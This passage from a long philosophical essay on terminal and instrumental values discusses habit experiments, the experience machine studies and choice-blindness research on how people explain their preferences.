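In the first experiment, students pressed a left or right pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist on that side. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. On average, the students reduced their pressing by 74 per cent for that wrist and by 2 per cent for the other. Those who had practised more were not significantly worse at stopping. The other experiments had similar results. With the loud noise, there was weak evidence in one comparison that people with 48 trials of practice had become less flexible than those with 4, but there was no such effect after 96 trials. In each of the last three experiments, the results favoured a model in which extra practice made no difference over one in which it did, by a factor of about four.

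De Wit and colleagues do not conclude that people lack habits. Many participants kept pressing for snacks they no longer wanted, but they did so just as much after one day of training as after three. Three days may be too few, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average to form a habit. Tricomi's participants also lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder for them to keep their goals in mind. This points to a weakness in the test, because someone who keeps pressing for a snack she no longer wants may have a strong habit or may just be bad at acting on what she wants.

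Later researchers have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a phone game made people less sensitive to the loss of a reward. But the most engaged players, who had practised more and won more, were more likely to keep acting on the reward's current value. Researchers can also test for habits by leaving the reward attractive and changing what the action does, so that pressing now prevents the reward. This is like reversing the agent's beliefs about penicillin. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this test did not reveal habits in people.

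### Why a habit is not yet an end

Suppose an experimenter did produce a perfect habit, and a woman kept pressing a key that delivered popcorn she could not bear to eat. Pressing the key would still not be a terminal value for her. The devaluation test shows that she isn't pressing for the popcorn, so either she has come to want to press the key, or the picture on the screen sets off the movement without her wanting anything.

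We can tell a desire from a habit by blocking the usual way of acting on it. If his bank closes, the miser will find another bank or hide his money under the floor, because he wants the money. A habit, by contrast, ties one movement to one set of cues. De Wit and colleagues mention a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but the strength of the habit did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate in a meeting room. To show that a rat had come to value pressing a lever for its own sake, an experimenter would have to find it learning something new, such as how to open a door, to reach the lever.

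Regret is another sign that someone values a thing for itself rather than pursuing it out of habit. A man who changed jobs last month may set out for his old office by mistake. When he notices, he turns around, having lost only a few minutes. If he had loved the old job, he would be sorry not to be going there.

Mill drew the same distinction between will and desire. We first will an action because we desire something, but with repetition the will can outlast the desire, so that "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". A drinker may reach for the bottle against his own considered preference. Less obviously, Mill wrote, a person may desire something only because he already wills it. Someone who has gone to the same seaside town every August may want to go again as August approaches, perhaps because of the habit. If she would rearrange her work and pay more to get there,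 going has become an end for her, even if habit produced the desire.

Allport did not distinguish between behaviour that persists and valuing something for its own sake. His evidence for functional autonomy included rats that repeat a learnt action when they are no longer hungry, and a mollusc that kept burrowing in time with the tides for several days in a laboratory tank. These examples show that behaviour can outlive its original cause, but not that a mollusc values burrowing, so they lend little support to what he said about the musician, who will go to some trouble to return to his instrument after an enforced absence.

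### Ends that people adopt because they are useful

People sometimes set out to acquire a new end, and have a good reason to, whereas Mill's miser came to love money without intending to. In *Choosing Ends* (1994), the philosopher David Schmidtz called an end "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery, if a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. For example, someone who wants to settle on a career can do so by coming to care about medicine or carpentry. She may choose medicine as a way of having a career, but she can then pursue it for its own sake.

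Harry Frankfurt, in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), explained why people need final ends. Someone with no terminal values would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, and the resulting boredom would drain their energy and attention. Final ends are therefore useful, partly because pursuing them gives people absorbing activity, which they value for itself.

Suppose a doctor tells a widower he will fall ill unless he finds something to care about. He joins a choir. At first he goes for his health, and it does him little good because he spends the rehearsals waiting for them to finish. By the spring he loves the music, and he would keep singing even if the doctor told him he was out of danger. He had an instrumental reason to acquire a terminal value, because he could protect his health only by caring about something for its own sake. He couldn't make himself love singing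 by deciding to, but he could join a choir, where he was likely to come to love it.

This complicates Strohmaier and Messerli's definition of a terminal preference as one that no other preference determines or justifies. They assume that in a well-functioning mind, the preferences that justify a preference also determine it. The widower's wish to stay healthy seems to justify his love of singing but no longer determines it. That wish probably justifies his *having* a preference for singing over silence, but not the preference itself, because it gives him no reason to find singing better.

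Schmidtz and Frankfurt also answer one version of the charge that terminal values are arbitrary. A person who can't name anything further that singing is good for may still have a reason to be someone who loves it. But this reason doesn't favor singing over other absorbing ends. Keeping bees might have served the widower as well, and a Pebblesorter with a lifetime of large heaps ahead of her has an end that is just as absorbing. Usefulness explains why it is good to have some ends or other, and it rules out those too easy or too dull to fill a life, but it leaves most of the choice between ends open.

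### Whether every preference rests on another

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn gives the standard view that a change of belief can explain a change in what a person wants as a means but, by definition, cannot explain a change in an intrinsic preference.

Richard Bradley, whose account of terminal preferences appealed to complete possible worlds, doubts that ordinary preferences are ever intrinsic in a strong sense. He was criticising the economist Ken Binmore, whom he reads as calling a preference intrinsic if nothing the person could learn would change it. Bradley points out that people want to be rich, attractive and healthy, but not if others would envy them enough to kill them. Even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs.

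Bradley is right that no everyday preference passes Binmore's test, but in some of his examples, such as the black hole case, the person may want the thing just as much as before but want something else more. We can often tell whether a belief has outweighed a want or removed its basis by asking what the person would miss. Someone who turns down chocolate ice cream because it is poisoned is still sorry to go without it, whereas nobody is sorry to go without penicillin after learning that it does nothing.

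The miser is a harder case. If the government withdraws his banknotes and he learns of it too late to exchange them, he may well stop caring about them, even though he loved them for themselves. His love depended on believing that they were money, and they were money only because other people would accept them. But this was a belief about what the notes were, and he didn't also need a belief about what he would get for them. A father's love for his daughter likewise depends on believing that she is his daughter, and this doesn't make her a means to anything.

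The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a more thorough objection. He asks us to imagine sorting genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which the others exist to pass on. No genes are actually terminal, though calling the chlorophyll genes terminal would correctly predict that a plant's other genes will evolve in ways that help to pass them on. The chlorophyll genes came early, so many later genes depend on them, and evolution can hardly replace them without breaking the rest. Ngo thinks human goals are similar. A child starts with a few goals and finds strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become goals, which lead to further strategies. What we call terminal goals are the ones that strongly influence many others and are difficult to replace.

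This describes the miser well, since saving began as a strategy and now controls everything else he does. But it predicts too much to be a complete account of human values. Readers of Ngo's argument pointed out that many people do a job for decades without coming to love it, and that others love something for its own sake the first time they try it.

Ngo's notion of power also needs the distinction it is supposed to replace. A diabetic's wish for insulin overrides almost everything else she has planned for the day, and she has no substitute for insulin, but a cure would end the wish overnight. Ngo can say that the diabetic's wish to live has power over her wish for insulin, because the first could end the second and not the other way round. That is true, but her wish to live can also lead her to suppress a craving for sweets. Sweets would still tempt her, whereas after a cure insulin would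 not. A goal can give way because a stronger one overrides it or because another goal no longer requires it, and only a goal that served another can give way for the second reason.

### Preferences that support each other

Strohmaier and Messerli give a general argument that some preferences must rest on no others. Suppose a person has *n* preferences and each rests on another. If we start from any one and keep moving to the preference it rests on, after *n* steps we have made *n* + 1 stops among *n* preferences. We must have stopped at one of them twice, so some of the preferences form a circle. If there are no circles, the chain has to end, and the preference where it ends is terminal. A person with infinitely many preferences could escape this conclusion, but a finite brain could not store them.

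The argument is valid, and it answers the suspicion that people have no terminal preferences, only points where they happened to stop calculating. It does not show which preferences are terminal or how many there are. It also depends on excluding circles of justification. Strohmaier and Messerli defend this exclusion with an example. A student prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money, and when asked why she prefers thought to money, she says it is because she prefers a career in philosophy. Her answers justify neither preference. Gilbert Harman, who discussed coherence theories of justification in *Change in View* (1986), was more tolerant of circles, and larger ones can look better than hers. People often defend a career, a marriage and a place to live by saying how well each fits the other two.

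Strohmaier and Messerli accept that circles are more plausible if "resting on" means only that a person would lose one preference without the other. Suppose Tom likes playing in a band partly because he likes the other members, and likes being with them partly because they play together. Let *p* be the strength of his wish to play and *f* the strength of his wish for their company. Each has a strength of 1 that is its own, and gains half the strength of the other:

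p = 1 + 0.5f

f = 1 + 0.5p

The solution is *p* = *f* = 2, so half of each wish's strength is its own and half comes from the other. If we remove both 1s, the equations become *p* = 0.5*f* and *f* = 0.5*p*, and the only solution is *p* = *f* = 0. Two wishes that each pass on only part of their strength therefore cannot sustain each other unless at least one has some strength of its own.

If each wish passed its full strength to the other, the equations would be *p* = *f* and *f* = *p*, which hold for any value the two share. Both wishes would then stay as strong as Tom's past had left them, with nothing outside the circle to support them. Neither would be terminal by Strohmaier and Messerli's definition. But Tom would want the two together, playing music with these friends, and not for the sake of anything else. Allowing circles therefore doesn't make everything instrumental, because a group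 of preferences can be terminal even when no member of it is.

The example also shows how a want can be terminal to a degree. The degree is the share of the want's strength that would remain if it stopped serving any other want. That share is one half for Tom's wish to play and zero for the diabetic's wish for insulin. It is also zero for a young man's wish for money if he saves only to buy a house. If he becomes a miser, the share may rise from zero to nearly one over forty years, with no particular day on which money changed from a means into an end.

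The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure such shares precisely, but a distinction of degree is still nearly as useful as a sharp one. When someone learns that a thing is useless, the borrowed part of her want for it should go and the rest should stay. A critic who calls the want arbitrary has to address the two parts separately, because the borrowed part is only as justified as the wants and beliefs it comes from.

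A gradual change is also easy to miss by introspection. When the miser was young, he saved for his old age, which was a good reason. At eighty, he may sincerely give the same reason when someone asks why he saves.

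## The experience machine and the test by thought experiment

Offering the old miser a guaranteed income would test his reason for saving. Most wants are harder to test in real life, so philosophers usually use thought experiments, in which they describe a thing without its normal consequences and ask whether we would still want it.

Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, applies this isolation test to biodiversity, which people may value because it keeps ecosystems stable or adds to scientific knowledge. To set these benefits aside, Gloor imagines a rare species of rodent that makes no difference to anything else. We can add that the rodents live on one remote island, no other plant or animal depends on them, and no scientist will ever study them. They have stopped breeding, and the last of them will die painlessly of old age. Someone who doesn't mind losing them probably valued biodiversity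 as a means. Someone who still minds may value it for its own sake, or may have failed to imagine a species that makes no difference. Gloor points out that people can mistake a means for an end when the two reliably go together.

We can also compare two cases that differ only in the thing we want to isolate. On the University of Virginia School of Law's *Free Range Podcast*, for example, the philosopher Ronald Sandler compares killing the last 1,000 members of a species with killing 1,000 common pigeons, and he thinks the first is worse. The same number of animals die either way, so he seems to care about something besides the individual animals. To find out whether he values the species for its own sake, he would also have to set aside whatever it does for its surroundings, as Gloor does with the rodents.

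### A machine for every experience

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known isolation test. It keeps all of a person's experiences and removes everything else. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a 1989 version in which you must decide whether to enter for the rest of your life, and once inside you will not remember having entered. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so you need not stay out to help other people.

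Nozick expected most people to refuse. Since the machine can provide any experience they could have outside it, and better ones, they must want something that is not an experience. He suggested that people want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. That argument needs a further step from what people want to what is good for them, because people might want things that do them no good. We don't need this step to find out what people's terminal values are, but most of the later experiments were about well-being, which affects what we can learn from them.

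### Whether people want only states of mind

Anyone who refuses the machine for Nozick's reason is a counterexample to the claim that people care only about their own states of mind. So is the mother in Yudkowsky's example, who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. A determined defender of the claim could answer that she would rather die than grieve. To rule this out, we can offer her a drug that would leave her certain, for the rest of a long life, that her son was safe. There are then four outcomes to consider, with invented utilities:

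| Outcome | She wants to believe he is safe | She wants him to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| He lives, and she believes it | 1 | 1 |
| He lives, but she believes he died | 0 | 1 |
| He dies, but she believes he lives | 1 | 0 |
| He dies, and she believes it | 0 | 0 |

The first and last outcomes are by far the most common in everyday life, and both mothers rank them the same way. They differ over the middle two. The first mother would take the drug and let him die, while the second would save him even if she had to spend the rest of her life believing she had failed.

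A defender who again replies that saving him felt important to her is confusing the expected utility of her act with the utility of the outcome she wanted. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky also explains why the mistake is tempting. To save her son, the mother has to imagine him alive, and imagining is a state of mind. But she imagines a living boy, and she acts to make that real. If she wanted only the state of mind, she would have to imagine herself imagining him alive and act to bring that about. He compares this to grinding up a recipe and putting it in the cake.

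Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. Even if he is right, those other desires may still be for things other than pleasure, just as a miser loves money for itself though he first wanted it for what it could buy. A more modest explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that some people may refuse the machine to avoid a moment's distress. The thought of floating in a tank is unpleasant, and people often avoid brief unpleasantness even when doing so makes them much less comfortable later, as when they put off going to the dentist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this explanation plausible but notes that nobody knows how much of the refusal it accounts for.

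### Learning that one is already inside

People may also refuse because they are reluctant to leave the life they have. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed reversing Nozick's question by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard put this question to undergraduates who had not studied philosophy and published the results in 2010. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling of his scenario, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. In the wording quoted in the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), a company connected you when it meant to connect someone else, and it will erase your memory of the conversation if you stay.

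De Brigard gave three groups of 24 students different information about their real lives:

| What they would return to | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| No description | 54% |
| A maximum-security prison in West Virginia | 13% |
| Life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The Monaco result is the most surprising, because half the students chose to stay even though leaving would have given them reality and, presumably, more pleasure. Neither a desire for reality nor a desire for pleasure explains this. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In a further version, he told students that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 per cent chose to stay. Basil Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

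Smith nevertheless criticized De Brigard's experiments. With groups of 24, the percentages are very imprecise. If 13 students out of 24 leave, the share in a larger population could plausibly be from about 35 to 72 per cent. Smith also objected that students who left would lose everyone they knew. Some may have stayed because they loved their friends rather than because they disliked change. They may have assumed that these friends were real people connected to the same machine, or loved them even if they were not.

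Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They describe a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had a very reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable supply that the other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their own supply, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. It is unlikely that most people in both groups happened to have the supply that suited them best.

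However, preferring what one has is not always a mistake. In another experiment, students were randomly given either a mug or a bar of chocolate, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord accept that these students may have become fond of their gifts, which would not be irrational. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, suggests that risk aversion may also make people reluctant to enter the machine.

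### What should Boris do?

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to remove these influences. He first gave Nozick's 1974 version to 79 first-year students and asked for their reasons. Sixty-six of them, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those 66 gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would not work properly. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, in which 46 per cent of the philosophers who preferred reality misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

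Another 9 per cent of Weijers's refusers accepted the story but thought it would be depressing to come out of the machine, which people do every two years in the 1974 version to choose new experiences. These students refused for the sake of their own experiences, so their refusals do not show that they want anything else.

Other students wrote that they had responsibilities to other people. In a study of well-being, this answer distorts the results, because the question is only what would be best for the person choosing. But it is relevant to what people want for its own sake. Someone who stays out of the machine because of her children does not believe that they will be fine without her, but she does seem to want something besides her own experiences. People can also be wrong about their reasons, or invent them afterwards, so these written explanations are only a rough guide.

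Familiar associations also make people's answers hard to interpret. About a tenth of the refusers said things like "the machine seems scary or unnatural", which Weijers attributed to an overactive imagination. Some of them may have been thinking of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines enslave the people they deceive, although in Nozick's later story the machine's owners are friendly. But Nozick thought the machine's artificiality was a reason to refuse it, so these answers need not be mistakes. The same uncertainty arises in Gloor's rodent case. Someone who has always associated extinction with damage may feel uneasy even when it causes no damage, and may be unable to tell whether the unease comes from habit or from caring about the species.

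Weijers then changed the story in three stages. He removed details that he thought irrelevant, asked people to choose for a stranger called Boris, and said that Boris had already unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences. Weijers put the effects of the three changes at 16, 12 and 12 percentage points in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). In the final version, 55 per cent of 77 students thought that Boris should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this version neither refutes nor supports the theory that only states of mind matter to well-being.

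Weijers's scenario about Boris is weaker evidence about terminal values, because students had to say what would be best for Boris "for himself", ignoring his family and friends. A student might think the machine is best for Boris and still not want to use it. By making Boris a stranger, Weijers removed attachments that might bias the answer, but people may want those attachments for their own sake.

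Even if most people chose the machine, that would not show that they are indifferent to reality. They may want reality but want a large increase in pleasure more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested this by making Boris's two possible lives equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 chose real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

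The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not offer "both lives are equally good" as an answer. However, only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. The encyclopedia also objects that Boris gives up no pleasure by choosing real life in this version. Even someone who was 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality, in case it matters too. So the result suggests that most people give reality some weight, though it could be very little.

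In later online surveys, Weijers asked Americans to choose for themselves. Of 140 people, 42 per cent would enter a machine that offered much better experiences than real life. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would no longer be in contact, 68 per cent would enter. In both versions the machine offered lifelike, improved copies of family and friends, so people who would stay out only while their families did may have wanted the real ones. But reality would also be lonelier without their families, and someone who cared only about her own experiences might change her mind for that reason. The 32 per cent who still refused are stronger evidence that some people care about more than their own experiences, because they turned down better experiences even though they could no longer have the company of the people they loved.

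Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without cutting them off from the world. In their study, 53 per cent accepted the pill, compared with 29 per cent for the machine, so many people who refuse the machine may not mind artificial pleasure itself. All these studies used Western samples, but a strong preference for something other than pleasure is not limited to the West. In 2021 K. Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant pleasure and no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent thought we should try to bring it about. But the question was about everyone's future, so some students may have been making a moral judgement instead of saying what they wanted for themselves.

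### Changing the starting point

Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity. We then ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. When a quantity can take many values, few are better than their neighbors, and it would be a coincidence if we were already at one of them.

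She may have a good explanation. Average human height could be about right because buildings and clothes suit it. The disadvantages of switching might also outweigh the benefits, or the risk might be too great. If she has no such explanation, we have reason to suspect that she prefers the present level only because it is the present one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs some changes and is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought.

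To apply the test to the experience machine, we need a quantity that can go up or down, such as the hours a person spends inside each day.

1. Nina has never used the machine, and she turns down an offer of even one hour a day. We cannot ask her about reducing the time, because she already spends none there. Her refusal does not suggest bias, since a person who wants as much real life as possible would already be at the best level.

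2. We therefore change her starting point. Nina learns that she has spent 12 hours of every day in the machine without noticing, and that those hours were the more enjoyable ones. We offer her 13 hours, and then 11.

3. If she turns down both, she has to explain why 12 hours, a figure she never chose, suits her best. She might say that any change would be hard to get used to.

4. To check this explanation, we can use what Bostrom and Ord call the double reversal test. A fault is about to reduce her time in the machine to 11 hours, and she asks the engineers to add an hour to keep it at 12. Years later the fault disappears, so her time will rise to 13 hours unless the engineers remove the extra one. If she lets it rise, she accepts both the 13 hours and the trouble of getting used to them. It then looks as though she turned them down before only because they were a departure from 12.

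If Nina instead accepts 11 hours, then 10, and so on until she spends no time in the machine, her preference for reality does not depend on where she started. She would have given up pleasure to return to where she was in the first step.

De Brigard and Weijers asked different people, so we do not know how many individuals would give the same answer from both starting points. We can estimate this roughly by assuming that each person always chooses reality, always chooses the machine, or always stays where they are. In Weijers's study, 84 per cent of those who started in reality chose it, which includes both the people who always choose reality and those who always stay put. Among De Brigard's students who started in the machine and had no description of reality, 54 per cent left, and these must all be people who always choose reality. If the two groups were alike, 54 per cent of people would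 always choose reality, 30 per cent would stay put, and 16 per cent would always choose the machine. Using De Brigard's version in which life outside is completely different, the figures are 41, 43 and 16 per cent.

These estimates may well overstate how many people prefer reality. De Brigard's groups were small, and leaving his machine meant giving up an ordinary life, whereas Nozick's machine offers an extraordinarily pleasant one. Still, his results are compatible with a large minority, or even a majority, wanting reality whether they start inside the machine or outside it.

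A person who believes the story, and would give up pleasure for reality from either starting point, probably wants something besides her own experiences. She may not know what it is, since the machine removes real friends, real achievements and true beliefs all at once. We could narrow it down by offering her a machine that she shares with her real friends, or one in which she really does write the novel. Her answer would not show that she is right to want it. Someone who chooses the machine from either starting point may still value reality, but less than the extra pleasure.

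An answer that changes with the starting point does not show that a person wants only pleasure. Someone who wanted only pleasure would choose whichever life had more of it, wherever she started, and would have left for Monaco. Someone who stays may be biased, or afraid of a change she would get used to, but she may also love the particular life she has. A mother who would not exchange her son for a happier child would have been just as unwilling to make the opposite exchange if she had raised the happier child. Her answer depends on where she started, but few people would call it a bias.

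## Explaining a choice one did not make

Most people who refuse the experience machine or want a better job can say why, but the reasons they give may not be their real ones. This matters for terminal values because someone could know everything she wants but be wrong about why she wants it, and so not know which of her wants are terminal.

Showing that someone is wrong about her reasons is hard because experimenters usually have nothing to compare her account with. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by asking people to explain choices they had not made.

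An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to explain the choice. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph and used sleight of hand to give the participant the face they had just rejected. Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs, with swaps at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. They also explained their choices on three trials without a swap.

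Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, 118 participants went through 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them, or 13 per cent, at the time. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the swapped photographs. Including these late detections, the total was no more than 26 per cent. People did no better when the two faces looked less alike, but they noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a swap.

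Participants must have invented some of their reasons. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman cannot have picked her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, so some people still had a trace of their real preference. One man said he had liked a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Most explanations were too general to assign to either face.

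Raters scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and confidence, without knowing which ones followed a swap. The scores did not differ between explanations given after a swap and those given without one. The two groups of explanations were also about equally long, contained as much laughter as each other, and were equally likely to be empty. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5 per cent of explanations.

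Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this similarity, that people normally confabulate (invent reasons without realising it) and truthful reports are the exception. The similarity is weak evidence for that, because someone looking at the face he did choose would probably praise the same features whether he remembered his reasons or made them up on the spot. But the result does mean that a confident, detailed explanation can be false.

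The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), researchers let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples before asking them to taste or smell their choice again. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

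### Four identical pairs of stockings

These experiments continued a line of research that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson began in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

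Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their choices. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause of the choice, much as they would when explaining a stranger's behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that outsiders who only heard a situation described often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it. These explanations can still be true, because a plausible reason is often the real one. A man who says he drank the water because he was thirsty is usually right, however he arrived at the answer.

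Ben Newell and David Shanks criticised this and much other evidence for such effects in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They argued that a fair test has to ask people about the information that actually guided their decision, ask before they forget, and be sensitive enough to pick up everything they know. They thought the stockings experiment failed this test because it asked about the wrong thing. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and always keeps the later pair unless it seems worse. Since all four pairs are the same, she ends up with the one on the far right. She was judging quality throughout, so if she says she chose it for its quality, she describes her reason correctly. She just hasn't noticed that her way of comparing the pairs favours the last one.

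This objection does not apply to the man who chose a blonde and then explained his choice by citing dark hair, though the demand for a sensitive test does. Johansson and colleagues concede that they would probably have recorded more detections if they had asked after each choice whether this was the right photograph. They reply that such questions rarely come up in ordinary life, where people are not on their guard. That is a good reason not to ask the question during the experiment, but it leaves open how many people noticed something and kept quiet.

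### Noticing the swap and saying nothing

To find out, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, moved the experiment to a computer, swapped 8 of 30 choices, and later asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs. They also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise.

| | Colour photographs | Black-and-white faces |
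|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps picked out later | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |

With the colour photographs, only 10 people reported the first swap when it happened, but 31 identified it later. Ten participants never mentioned any swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened after unreported swaps as well as reported ones.

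Grassi and colleagues conclude that many supposedly blind participants were merely reluctant to speak. The evidence is strong for the colour photographs but weaker for faces, where people failed to pick out most of the swaps they had not reported, although unfamiliar faces are also hard to remember. Swaps were also easier to notice in the computer task, where people reported well over half of them at the time, compared with 13 per cent in the 2005 card trick. A person who watches a photograph slide across a table has less reason to suspect an error than one who sees the wrong picture on a screen.

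Eight of the ten participants who noticed the swap but stayed silent said they had explained the picture in front of them. They knew they had not chosen it, but they had no trouble giving reasons for choosing it. If it is that easy, people could also produce reasons when they have forgotten their real ones or never knew them.

A different kind of questioning may help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the card trick with 30 students. After one of the three swaps, the experimenter left the photograph face down and interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes. She asked the student to go back to the moment when the two faces appeared, then asked questions such as "What do you look at first?" and "What happens after this?", but never "why". When students started to justify the choice or generalise about their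 tastes, she brought them back to that moment. They turned the photograph over only after the interview.

After these interviews, students detected 20 of 25 swaps, compared with 16 of 48 when the experimenter had only asked them why they chose the face. The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped, though the authors checked that she had not suggested what the faces looked like. A more serious problem is that spending half an hour recalling a face should make it easier to recognise, whether or not it gives anyone access to their reasons. To separate these effects, an experimenter could interview another group for just as long about the faces alone. The students did describe things that a simple "why" had not brought out, such as imagining how a woman would react if they said hello. Nobody could check these descriptions, but Petitmengin and colleagues at least show that people often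 retain more about a choice than their first explanation suggests.

### From a promotion to respect

People usually look for a terminal value by asking "Why do I want that?" until they have no further answer. Suppose Ruth, a teacher, wants to become deputy head of her school and asks herself why.

1. She wants the promotion because it would give her a say in how the school works.
2. She wants a say because her colleagues would then take her views seriously.
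3. She wants them to take her views seriously because that would mean they respected her.
4. She wants their respect, and cannot think of anything she wants it for.

Respect seems to be a terminal value for Ruth, and the promotion a means to it. But she may have invented any of these answers, and that conclusion depends on which ones she invented.

Suppose first that her last school dismissed her when nobody would speak up for her, and that she has wanted her colleagues' respect ever since as protection against losing her job. She does not make the connection. At the fourth question, she tells herself that respect is simply worth having, as most people would agree, and stops there, so an instrumental value looks terminal. If she had a job she could never lose, she might find that she hardly cared what the staff thought.

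The opposite mistake, taking a terminal value for an instrumental one, is just as easy. Suppose Ruth does want respect for its own sake but thinks it would be vain to say so. Being asked why she wants it also suggests that there should be a further purpose. So she answers that a respected deputy can do more for the pupils, which is plausible and perhaps true. She believes it, and respect now looks like a means of helping them. She might discover otherwise if her plan for the school succeeded and a colleague got all the credit. The pupils would be no worse off, but she would still feel that she had lost something she wanted.

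An invented reason near the beginning can lead Ruth to a real terminal value that is not the one behind her wish for promotion. She may want the promotion mainly for the salary but first answer that she wants influence in the school, because that sounds better. Her later answers could all be true, since she may also want influence, and want it for the sake of respect. But if another school offered her the same salary with no influence, she would be happy to go.

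A long chain of reasons is therefore less trustworthy than any one reason in it. Suppose, for illustration, that Ruth has a 0.8 chance of being right about each of her three reasons, and the same chance of being right that there is no fourth. If her errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain is correct is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. But her errors probably would not be independent. If she likes to think of herself as unselfish, for example, that could distort every answer in the same direction. Her reasons may then fit together because of how she sees herself.

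Petitmengin's interviews suggest that Ruth should begin by recalling the last time she badly wanted the promotion and what had just happened. If a younger colleague had talked over her in a meeting, respect is a better candidate than money. If her mortgage payment had gone up, her first answer looks doubtful. She could also look at what she has done, such as whether she once turned down a better-paid job with less standing. Or she could imagine a promotion that nobody would ever hear about and ask whether she would still want it. None of these methods is infallible, but they depend less on her ability to think of a good reason, which the choice-blindness experiments give us cause to distrust.

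### Being wrong about the want itself

So far Ruth has been wrong only about why she wants the promotion. She could also be wrong about wanting it. Perhaps ambitious teachers of her age usually apply for such posts, and she has assumed that she wants one too, though her heart sinks whenever a vacancy comes up.

Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people commonly make this second mistake. They accepted that a person knows her own feelings, evaluations and plans better than an observer does, and restricted their claim to the processes that produce them. The blog essay *The limits of introspection* cites their work to support a much bolder suggestion, that we make up our own goals as we go along. Their experiments do not establish that, because the shoppers did prefer the stockings on the right, whatever caused the preference.

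Likewise, nothing in the face experiment suggests that people were wrong about which woman they found more attractive when they pointed to her. Their later mistakes were about which face they had chosen and why. The first mistake may be partly a failure of memory or attention, although *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* concludes that poor memory alone is not enough to produce the effect.

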